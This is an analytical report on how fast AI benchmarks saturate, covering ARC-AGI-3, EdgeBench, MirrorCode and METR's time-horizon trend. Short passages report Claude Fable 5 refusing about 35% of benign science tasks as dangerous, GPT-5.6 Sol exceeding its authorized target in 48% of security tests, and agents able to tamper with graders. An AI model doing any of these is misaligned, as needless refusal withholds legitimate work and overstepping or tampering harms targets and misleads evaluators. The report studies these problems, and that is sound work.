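A more elaborate scaffold can make up for a weaker model. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened on screen, and use it to plan moves. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games this way, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored 99%. These scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, and because anyone can study the public games. But in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder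 (2026) describes an agent that scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics card. The agent saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files so it didn't have to rediscover them.

The adapted column is more useful for predicting what AI systems will do at work, because companies sell their models with these memory features turned on, and people can also remember their recent thoughts. By that column, ARC-AGI-3 saturated in less than six months. The standard scaffold is reasonable for comparing models. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize uses it because settings specific to one provider would make comparisons unfair. ARC Prize also thinks that a future general AI should manage with only its own notes.

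ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is a general AI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and a player can learn everything about them by playing. But work at the television station described earlier in this report involves an advertiser, a contract and a sales manager who may be unavailable.

### Tasks that take people days

The ARC-AGI-3 games are short, so they provide little evidence about long work. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) has 134 tasks that took human experts an estimated 57.2 hours on average and up to 320. They include scientific data analysis, large software projects, optimization problems, office work, computer-checked proofs and games. The agent has at least 12 hours. It can test its work any number of times and submit a version to a separate judge, which runs hidden tests and returns a score or comments.

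In one task, an agent had to reconstruct the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It submitted 224 versions in 12 hours, but only 27 noticeably improved its best score. That score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 in a few jumps. The largest came after the judge's comments showed that one part of the analysis was limiting the overall result.

Individual runs are this uneven, but the average over all tasks follows a smooth curve. If S is the best score so far and t is the time spent, then

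S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here S_max is the level at which the score flattens out, t_mid is the time the agent takes to reach half that level, and β sets the steepness. To explain the shape, the researchers suppose that solving any part of a task makes other parts easier to solve. Progress would then be slow at first, when the agent has little to build on, and slow again at the end, when little is left to solve. The curve uses the logarithm of time, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from six to twelve. It fits well, and the first 6.5 hours were enough to predict the rest to within a point. But other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, so the good fit is weak evidence for the researchers' explanation.

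Claude Opus 4.8 had the best results, with 39.0 points after two hours, 45.7 after four, 49.8 after eight and 51.3 after twelve. Fitting the formula to the first three scores gives an S_max of about 54 and correctly predicts the twelve-hour score. On this curve, another twelve hours would add only about 1.5 points, and even two more days would not saturate the benchmark. *EdgeBench* says that S_max describes the period measured and is not an absolute limit.

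The agents learned something during a run. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 points in one continuous 12-hour run, against 36.1 for the best of six separate two-hour attempts. If only luck mattered, the six attempts would have had the advantage, since each was a new chance.

Newer models also learn faster. On 18 tasks where all models started at about the same level, the points gained in two hours rose about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. ByteDance Seed describes the trend as a doubling every three months. Scores are capped at 100, so the gains can't keep doubling for long even if models keep improving. The July results leave out Claude Fable 5, released a month earlier, and all later models, so the best score today is probably well above 51.3.

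MirrorCode, which Epoch AI built with the evaluation organization METR, measures the length of a task by the size of the program involved. The agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, using the manual and a working copy it can run any number of times. The programs range from small utilities to whole programming languages, and the benchmark could in principle include something as large as the Linux kernel.

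On Epoch AI's podcast, Tom Adamczewski said that the hardest program the best models had definitely rebuilt was a text converter of about 16,000 lines. Adamczewski guessed that it would take an experienced programmer several weeks without AI, but called the guess extremely speculative. The models had made substantial progress on programs of around 100,000 lines, such as Apple's Pkl language, but had not finished them within about a billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Models had saturated many of the project's early tasks before the benchmark came out.

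This is good evidence that length alone doesn't stop an agent. But MirrorCode's tasks are unusually well suited to AI, because the agent can run the working copy to find out anything about what the program should do and to check its own progress. Many of the originals are also public software, so a model may have been trained on their source code, even though it can't look at it during the test.

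### Compared with the static tests

Three of the agent benchmarks in the table have passed 90%. SWE-bench Verified took at most 21 months, τ²-Bench's telecom tasks took two, and ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted scaffold took at most six. Among the exams, GPQA Diamond took at most 25 months, the hardest tier of FrontierMath about 22, and MMLU up to 52. So these three agent benchmarks have risen at least as fast as the exams. OSWorld has been slower and was still at 85% after 26 months.

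Three cases aren't many, and the comparison is biased towards showing a faster rise on agent benchmarks. These benchmarks are newer on average, so they came out when models were better and companies had far more money to spend on training. It is fairer to compare two benchmarks from the same builder. ARC-AGI-2, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a static test in which the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one into the other. It came out in March 2025, and ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July 2026, so scores took at most 16 months to pass 90%. On ARC-AGI-3, they took less than half as long with the adapted scaffold. With the standard scaffold, they had not passed 90% after eight months and could still take about as long as on ARC-AGI-2.

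High scores on the static ARC-AGI-2 did not immediately carry over to the interactive ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on the first and 7.8% on the second. Many smaller models still have a similar gap, such as Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, with 81.7% and 2.6%. The delay was short for frontier models, though, and GPT-6 Astra closed most of the gap within two months.

Premise 2 therefore holds for short tasks in closed environments with mechanical grading. For tasks that take people days, EdgeBench has one round of results and MirrorCode has no overall score, so nobody can yet say how fast scores on either are rising.

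### When a rising score misleads

The 95.5% score on SWE-bench Verified is suspiciously high. Some of the benchmark's tests reject correct patches, and if those faults affected more than 5% of the problems, a programmer who hadn't seen the solutions could not score 95%. Either the faults are rarer than that, or the model passes some faulty tests by matching their specific requirements. It could have learned these in training, since the problems and their solutions are public.

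OpenAI's cybersecurity results show how much exposure of this kind might matter. ExploitBench asks a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it. Because the model might have read about these flaws, OpenAI built a second version from flaws of the previous three months, and the score fell to 39%. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so not all of the drop is contamination. But a forecaster who saw only the original version would have thought the problem solved, even though GPT-6 Astra was still far from a perfect score on the newer one. The newer version also shows a larger relative improvement between the two models, from 5.5% to 39% rather than from 78.5% to 100%, so contamination had exaggerated the models' ability and hidden some of the progress.

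Private test questions give less protection than they used to. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of puzzles in the style of a public set, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successes. The model would then have practised for the private questions without seeing them. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, perhaps unintentionally. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's number codes for colours, though the prompt had not mentioned them. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation recommends making private games unlike the public ones. That should help, but developers can invent games as well as puzzles, and outsiders can't check what a company trained on.

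Agents can also cheat in a way that isn't possible on an exam, because they can act on the computer that grades them. Some do overstep their limits. In a test of difficult or impossible security tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards. GPT-6 Astra never did. To prevent tampering, EdgeBench keeps its hidden tests in a separate environment, so the agent can send work to the judge but can't open the judge's files. Older benchmarks that run the agent and the tests in the same environment depend more on the agent not cheating.

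Larger budgets can raise a score without any change in the model. A MirrorCode run can use a billion tokens, and at that scale some of the progress comes from developers paying for longer runs. ARC-AGI-3 is a partial exception. In the standard scaffold, GPT-6 Astra cost $48,000 to run at medium effort but $26,000 at maximum, because it needs more moves when it thinks less. The 99.9% run cost only $19,000. That is still about $340 per game, compared with the roughly $18 ARC Prize paid people for each game they finished.

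Some problems lower scores instead. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on one agent benchmark because it mistook science questions for dangerous ones, and handed those tasks to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. ARC Prize at first declined to run its official tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic's data retention rules would have exposed the private questions, so the leading model of June 2026 has no official ARC-AGI-3 score.

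### Formats with room left

In May 2026, Epoch AI saw plenty of room in all four of its proposed departures from the classic exam format. To test how models handle pictures, its staff laid out the parts of an IKEA product and asked models to find the step in the manual that first used each part. The top models scored about 40%. For longer tasks, Epoch AI suggested playing many card games in a row, to see whether a model improves with practice as people do, and very large software projects, such as writing a compiler that matches the ones programmers use.

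Where outputs are hard to grade, Epoch AI recommends using the judges who already assess people's work. The official judges of the International Mathematical Olympiad have marked AI solutions by the same rules as the students' solutions, and a law review or a short-story contost could judge AI submissions in a similar way. The remaining option is to ask for more than people can do, using unsolved mathematics problems or tasks with no maximum score, such as making a program run faster.

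Epoch AI listed ARC-AGI and other video-game benchmarks among the picture-based tests with room to grow, but ARC-AGI-3 was at 99.9% four months later. Yet even ordinary benchmarks made of programming tasks with automatic tests can still be hard. In September, GPT-6 Astra passed only 28% of the 30 tasks in a test of Android app development, according to Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*. With so few tasks, the true figure could be anywhere from 13% to 42%. The average run got 82% of the way to a complete solution, so the agent usually did most of the work but didn't finish. Because the test is pass/fail, a modest improvement in reliability could raise the score very quickly.

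### Can a test still show what AI cannot do?

AI companies have used benchmarks to argue that a model is safe to release. If a model fails tasks that a dangerous system would pass, the company can say that the model is not yet dangerous in that way. A saturated benchmark can't support this argument. It gives only a lower bound on ability, because a model with a perfect score might also pass harder tasks.

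When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the model had already reached the top of the tests that the company used to rule out a high level of autonomy. Anthropic instead surveyed 16 of its own researchers, which is a poor substitute for a test. They said the model could not fully replace an entry-level remote colleague.

Harder tests are possible, and Epoch AI's list suggests where to look for them, but they are slow and expensive to build. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, and a benchmark that takes six months to prepare may saturate before it is finished. Greg Burnham proposes on Epoch AI's podcast to publish a few hard tasks early and see whether models can do them before building the rest. That would save a lot of wasted effort, but a company that wants to rule out a danger still needs tasks that are relevant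 to the danger and too hard for the model.

Scores can also depend heavily on the scaffold around the model, and harder tasks won't fix that. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8% in July 2026. In the same month, with a better scaffold and no change to the model, it scored 95% on the public games. Anyone who treated the official score as an upper bound would have greatly underestimated how well the model could play these games.

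## Task length as a scale of difficulty

To extrapolate from one-day tasks to one-month tasks, a forecaster needs a scale of difficulty that covers both. Task length can serve as that scale under Premise 3, which assumes that longer tasks are harder in the same way as shorter ones, only more so. Most of the evidence on this premise comes from the evaluation organization METR and from people who have reanalysed its published data.

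### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon. Its 170 tasks all involved software or research and took people between one second and 16 hours. They came from three collections. SWAA has single steps that take seconds, HCAST has jobs in software, machine learning and security, and RE-Bench has a few open-ended problems in machine-learning research.

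METR first times skilled professionals on the tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that these professionals earn $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour for succeeding and for beating everyone else's time, which push the times down. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so one very slow person raises the result less than in an ordinary average. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length.

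An AI agent then attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt passes or fails. For each model, METR fits a curve that gives the probability p of success on a task that takes people a time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

The fit chooses h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

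80% horizon = h / 4^(1/β)

METR gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar tasks. It calculates its confidence intervals by repeating the fit on random resamples of the families, tasks and attempts.

A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. METR measured GPT-5's at 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, respectively, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The 80% horizon is a better guide to what someone could delegate, though even a one-in-five failure rate is too high for many jobs. METR warned in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a summary of the original paper, that AI could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance.

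A model with a 50% horizon of four hours will solve some four-hour tasks nearly every time and others almost never, rather than having an even chance on each. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that when a model attempted the same task repeatedly, the attempts all passed or all failed in 83% of cases. That figure would be about 60% if METR's fitted probabilities were right and every attempt were independent.

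### What a steady doubling implies

METR's main finding is that the horizon of the best models has grown exponentially. We can combine this trend with the fitted curve to work out how scores on a benchmark of long tasks should rise.

Suppose every task on a benchmark takes people the same time t. Let the frontier horizon be h₀ today and double every D months, so that after m months it is h₀ × 2^(m/D). Putting this into METR's formula gives

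p(m) = 1 / (1 + 2^(−β(m − M)/D)), where M = D × log₂(t / h₀)

This is a logistic curve in calendar time. It passes 50% after M months, and its steepness depends only on β and D. Task length appears only in M, so a benchmark of longer tasks follows the same curve later.

Suppose the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, close to the ratio for GPT-5. Then β is about 0.86, and each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success by about 1.82. Raising the success rate from 10% to 90% increases the odds 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9. That takes about 7.4 doublings, or 26 months at METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months per doubling. A second benchmark with tasks 200 times as long would lag the first by log₂ 200, or about 7.6 doublings, which is 27 or 28 months.

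*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, includes a naive extrapolation in which the 50% horizon reaches 200 hours in July 2027. Anchored to that date, the formula gives the following schedule.

| Human time per task | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | February 2024 | April 2025 | May 2026 |
| 8 hours | January 2025 | February 2026 | April 2027 |
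| 40 hours | September 2025 | November 2026 | December 2027 |
| 200 hours | June 2026 | July 2027 | August 2028 |
| 2,000 hours | June 2027 | July 2028 | August 2029 |

The forecast months are much more precise than the evidence supports. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 2.1 to 4.9 months. Raising the success rate on 200-hour tasks from its expected level in November 2026 to 90% takes six doublings, so that interval alone puts the date anywhere from late 2027 to spring 2029.

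Still, the schedule explains why models can seem to have made no progress on long tasks when they have nearly saturated benchmarks of short ones. Scores on the benchmark of 200-hour tasks reach 10% at about the time scores on the benchmark of one-hour tasks reach 90%. On a benchmark of 2,000-hour tasks, each about a year's work, models would have scored only about 1% in spring 2026, although by this calculation they were little more than two years from 50%. A score near zero is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark will last. It isn't evidence for the schedule either, because we would see the same score if models were never going to manage such tasks.

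Real benchmarks usually mix tasks of different lengths, which makes scores rise more slowly. If the lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one hour to 200 hours, scores take about 34 months to rise from 10% to 90%, instead of 26. But METR's tasks differ in difficulty even when they take people equally long, so scores on a benchmark of more uniform tasks could rise much faster.

The derivation depends on three assumptions, any of which could be wrong: that the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, that β is the same for every model, and that difficulty rises evenly with each doubling of task length.

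### The doubling time since March 2025

METR has published three main versions of its trend. The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with a possible speed-up to every four months in 2024. Some news reports now mistakenly give four months as the original result. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, used a revised set of tasks, and the update by Kinniment and colleagues followed in November.

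| Set of tasks | Models included | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First suite, 170 tasks | since 2019 | 6.4 months | 5.3 to 7.3 |
| First suite | since 2023 | 5.4 months | 4.2 to 6.9 |
| First suite | since 2024 | 3.6 months | |
| Time Horizon 1.1, 228 tasks | since 2023 | 4.3 months | 3.5 to 5.3 |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2024 | 2.9 months | |
| November 2026 update | | 3.6 months | 2.1 to 4.9 |

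The starting date affects the estimated doubling time more than the set of tasks does. On the first suite, the doubling time falls from 6.4 months to 3.6 when models from before 2024 are excluded. The November figure therefore shows no faster growth than METR's original tasks showed for recent models. It suggests that the rapid growth of 2024 and 2025 has continued, which matters for the forecast because at 6.4 months per doubling, the rise from 10% to 90% would take almost four years.

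The choice of tasks also affects estimated time horizons. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly to fix confusing instructions, scoring errors or tasks that were easy to cheat on. It also moved to different evaluation software, which had only a small effect. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. These shifts made the trend steeper, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened by about a fifth even though the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

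By early 2026 the suite was running out of hard tasks. The November update added some that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. It also added open-ended tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on these. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

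Very few people have done the longest tasks. Of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that METR rated at eight hours or more, it had timed successful human attempts at only five. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November suite are also estimates. Such times are hard to measure because one attempt at a 200-hour task would take a professional five weeks and cost $10,000 to $20,000 at METR's basic rates, before bonuses, and the attempt might fail. As horizons get longer, the scale relies more on researchers' estimates of human times and less on measurements.

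To avoid timing people, *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates each task's difficulty from which models solve it, then converts that difficulty into human time with a fitted formula. By this method, the 50% horizon doubles about every six months, and the best model in the study had a horizon of roughly two hours. This supports exponential growth, though slower than in METR's recent estimates. The support is only partly independent, because the conversion assumes that difficulty and human time are closely related.

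### Kinds of task where length works less well

METR's original tasks all involved software or research. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, METR's Kwa and Cheng (2025) applied the method to nine other sets of results. They fitted the curve directly when they had scores for individual tasks or for groups of easy and hard ones. When they had only a total score, they assumed the average slope from METR's tasks, which matches the one-fifth ratio used above, and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. This estimate can be far off when the horizon is much longer or shorter than the benchmark's typical task.

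Science questions, contest mathematics and programming all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. The horizon on mock papers of the AIME, an American mathematics contest, doubled about every three months. Horizons for using a computer's graphical interface were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's driving system grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months, though Kwa and Cheng used a different method for it. If the system's success curve had the same slope as the one for software, raising its success rate from 10% to 90% on drives of a fixed length would take about 12 years.

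Scores on OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, suggest that the short horizon for computer use meant only a delay, though this is a rough test. If the horizon on OSWorld was about two minutes in March 2025 and doubled every four months, it would have been close to half an hour by June 2026. People typically finish OSWorld's tasks in minutes, so that month's best score of 85% is about what we would expect.

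Premise 3 can hold even if each domain has its own horizon, as long as longer tasks within each domain are harder. For some types of task, length barely affects difficulty. A question about a long film, for example, may require finding only two or three moments in it. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Kwa and Cheng extrapolated that its score would drop below 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes, an absurd figure for a model of that generation. To check whether irrelevant footage explained the result, they also used a benchmark that marks which parts of each video matter, but the length of those parts didn't clearly predict success either.

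Price was no better as a measure of difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 was not significantly related to what the client paid. Kwa and Cheng found this surprising because the work resembles METR's own software tasks.

The strongest evidence for length came from LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, where human time predicted difficulty very well. But Kwa and Cheng suspect that its longer problems are also harder in other ways, for example by needing a cleverer idea. The same may be true of METR's tasks. Renaming 10,000 files by hand could take a person forty hours, but a model would finish in seconds. Length is a useful scale only when longer tasks are also harder in other ways, so a forecast for a new benchmark depends on how its builders made the tasks long.

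Kwa and Cheng acknowledge that their choice of benchmarks may also bias their comparison towards domains with fast progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found recent acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, where models attempt unusual machine-learning problems without external tools, a setup developers had not focused their training on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The WeirdML result is a reason to be cautious about applying a 3.6-month doubling time to other areas, but it does not prove that progress there is slower.

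METR's tasks also tend to be tidy. Witkin (2026), in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, objects that no model scored above 30% on the messier half of them. This shows that messy tasks are harder than tidy ones of the same length, so length alone can't measure difficulty. For a forecast, it matters more whether scores are rising as fast on the messy tasks as on the tidy ones. If they are, messiness delays saturation, as short horizons did on OSWorld.

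### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated abilities and difficulties on one scale and used a flexible curve, called a spline, to relate average difficulty to the time humans take, while still allowing tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

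The spline was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute ones. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

To check that they weren't fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results on each group from the other four. Their estimates did better than a straight-line version of METR's model on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the spline and the straight line gave nearly the same curve, so the flat stretch affects the earlier part of the trend more than its current value.

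Using task length as the scale also makes little difference to the trend. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability instead of its horizon, and rescaled the ability estimates to fit METR's chart, the two sets of points were almost identical (R² = 0.996). They suggest that METR may have been measuring a general ability on these tasks and expressing it in minutes.

If ability grows steadily, scores on tasks of a single length should follow a logistic curve at about the same speed, whether or not difficulty rises evenly with length. But the delay between benchmarks in the schedule above depends on how much harder the longer tasks are. METR's formula implies that 30-minute tasks should lag two-minute tasks by almost four doublings, or 14 months at the current rate, while the spline implies a lag close to zero.

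Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect the straight line to continue past the current range, where new tasks might also be unusually easy or unusually hard for their length. Results on shorter tasks can't show which is true. If 200-hour tasks are about as difficult for AI as 40-hour ones, benchmarks of them could saturate more than eight months sooner than the table indicates. If they require something that 40-hour tasks don't, saturation could take years longer.

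METR had already accepted part of the criticism. In January 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa wrote in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* that some kind of spline would be better than the logistic curve at describing how a model's success falls with task length. The logistic curve has only two parameters per model, so its top and bottom can't be adjusted separately, and a model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. Kwa explained that METR had wanted an easily understood method and had added the 80% horizon as something of an afterthought.

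### Other curves and other trends

Changing the curve has a noticeable but limited effect on the estimated horizons. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR's Alexander Barry (2026) fitted about ten alternative curves to the results for Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The reasonable alternatives differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and two for the 80% horizon. Most lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon.

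One reason is that models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. METR's curve gives such failures an extremely low probability for a strong model, so it flattens to fit them when they occur. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the changed results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over two hours.

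This affects the predicted speed of the rise from 10% to 90%. In METR's standard fit, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about a tenth of its 50% horizon. With that ratio, the rise would take 10.5 doublings, or about 38 months. In the altered data, the 80% horizon was between a fifth and a quarter of the 50% horizon, which shortens the rise to about two years. The estimate of 26 months therefore depends partly on giving little weight to a few strange failures on easy tasks.

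Barry's comparison also supports the assumption that longer tasks only shift the curve. Of the versions compared, the one with a single slope for every model best predicted results on task families left out of the fitting. If stronger models' performance declined faster or slower with task length than weaker models' did, separate slopes should have predicted better, unless the difference was too small to detect in so few tasks. It is therefore reasonable to use the same slope for weak and strong models within the range that METR's suite covers.

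The 80% horizon is more controversial. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% figures are off by a factor of ten. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, explains that Moss allows tasks of the same length to vary in difficulty. That produces two success curves, one for a task of typical difficulty and a flatter one for the average over all tasks of that length, and the 80% horizon depends heavily on which curve is used. The average curve is the right one for predicting a benchmark score, because the score is also an average over easy and hard tasks, but someone planning to delegate one ordinary task might prefer the typical curve.

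Moss's other objection is more serious for long-range forecasts. Four reasonable models of how horizons grow over time, including steady doubling, fit METR's data about equally well but give very different forecasts. We therefore can't tell from past data whether growth will stay exponential, speed up or slow down, and the last rows of the schedule depend most on this. A commenter on shash42's *How to game the METR plot* makes a compatible point in METR's favour, that many different success curves still produce an exponential trend in the horizons measured so far.

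### Wide intervals near the top of the suite

When a model can do most of the tasks, its estimated horizon depends on the few that remain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, describes the task suite as nearly saturated and advises against taking the figure literally.

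Adding long tasks makes the estimates less uncertain. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Barry thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than any choice of curve, because about 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to 30 hours.

A few tasks can change a model's time horizon considerably. The five RE-Bench problems are public, so Barry recalculated the horizons with only the private tasks. Most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from almost 12 hours to just over seven. Opus 4.6 had succeeded in every attempt at two of the RE-Bench problems, on which Opus 4.5 had scored 0% and 50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Opus 4.6 was also good at similar optimization problems, and Barry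 thinks its scores were legitimate.

Mistakes in the analysis also have larger effects near the top of the scale. Until March 2026, METR's fit included a term that made the curves slightly too flat. Removing it lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

These uncertainties are large in hours but shift a forecast's dates relatively little. If a horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the forecast is off by one doubling, or 3.6 months. The drop from 12 hours to seven shifts it by less than three months. Even the whole interval from 5.3 to 66 hours covers only 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months. An error in the doubling time shifts a forecast far more over several years, because it affects every doubling.

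### How long do the tasks really take people?

METR's fit treats each task's human time as exact, but the times are rough. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human completion times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. A task estimated at eight hours could easily take two hours or thirty.

These errors make the strongest models' 50% horizons look too long. The tasks with the longest listed times are more likely to be ones whose lengths METR overestimated, just as the highest score on a noisy exam probably involved some luck. Barry tried to correct for this by adding more noise, seeing how the results changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The correction lowered frontier horizons by about 30%, but any reduction from zero to 60% was plausible. A cruder check, which capped task lengths at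 eight hours, lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15%. Some were still above eight hours, so a few wildly exaggerated task lengths can't fully explain the long horizons.

METR also ignores failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length. If several people give up on a task after six hours and one finishes in four, the listed length is four hours, although a typical professional would probably need longer. METR argues that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published in late November, found that counting the failures raises horizons by 28 to 47%, roughly offsetting Barry's correction.

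ErnestScribbler also carried the uncertainty about human times into the final results. The confidence intervals for horizons became 14% wider, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon without changing the growth rate.

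An error changes the growth rate only if it affects long tasks differently from short ones. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias outsiders can't test for without more data from METR. Hard tasks would then look shorter than they should, and the real doubling time would be shorter than the published one. Relying on estimates could have the opposite effect. If researchers tend to overestimate how long the largest tasks would take, the newest models get too much credit and the trend looks too fast. The schedule depends most on tasks that take weeks, and nearly all of them lack a successful human attempt to compare with the estimate.

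## Whether errors add up over long tasks

Better estimates of human time would not settle whether month-long tasks are just longer versions of day-long ones. People who think they differ in kind usually argue that agents make small mistakes, any one of which can ruin a task, and that a long task gives them more chances to make one. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its mistakes are independent, and it never recovers from one, its chance of completing an n-step task is pⁿ.

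| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that scores 99% on a test of single steps finishes only about a third of 100-step tasks and almost no 1,000-step ones.

### What compounding would do to a benchmark

The table also shows that an agent that makes mistakes a tenth as often can handle tasks ten times as long at the same success rate, though people usually take this arithmetic as bad news for long tasks.

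Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step. When ε is small, the chance of finishing n steps is approximately

success = e^(−nε)

A score of 10% requires nε, the number of steps times the error rate per step, to be 2.30, and a score of 90% requires it to be 0.105. Raising the score from 10% to 90% therefore requires cutting the error rate about 22-fold, however long the task is. On a 100-step benchmark the rate has to fall from 2.3% to 0.1%, and on a 1,000-step benchmark from 0.23% to 0.01%.

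A 22-fold fall in the error rate is about 4.5 halvings. Under pure compounding, halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can finish, so errors should halve every 3.6 months, the latest doubling time from Kinniment and colleagues. The rise from 10% to 90% would then take about 16 months, compared with 26 months under METR's curve. A benchmark with ten times as many steps would start its rise a year later and take just as long.

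The rise would slow over time, though. Going from 10% to 50% would take six months, from 50% to 90% another ten, and from 90% to 99% another twelve.

Compounding errors delay saturation, but they prevent it only if the error rate stops falling. If agents got stuck at one mistake per 1,000 steps, they could still score 90% on a 100-step benchmark, but they would never get past 37% on a 1,000-step one and would stay near zero on a 10,000-step one. Strong models occasionally fail trivial tasks, which distorts METR's curves. These failures might be a sign of such a floor on the error rate, but there are too few to tell whether their rate has stopped falling.

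### The half-life model

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used human working time instead. In this model an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, as measured by how long the work would take a person. Its 50% time horizon h is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance, and its chance of completing a task of length t is

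success = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, so an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two.

The model has only one free parameter, so the 50% horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon should be 0.322 times as long as the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh as long, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth. We can check the 80% figure against METR's measurements.

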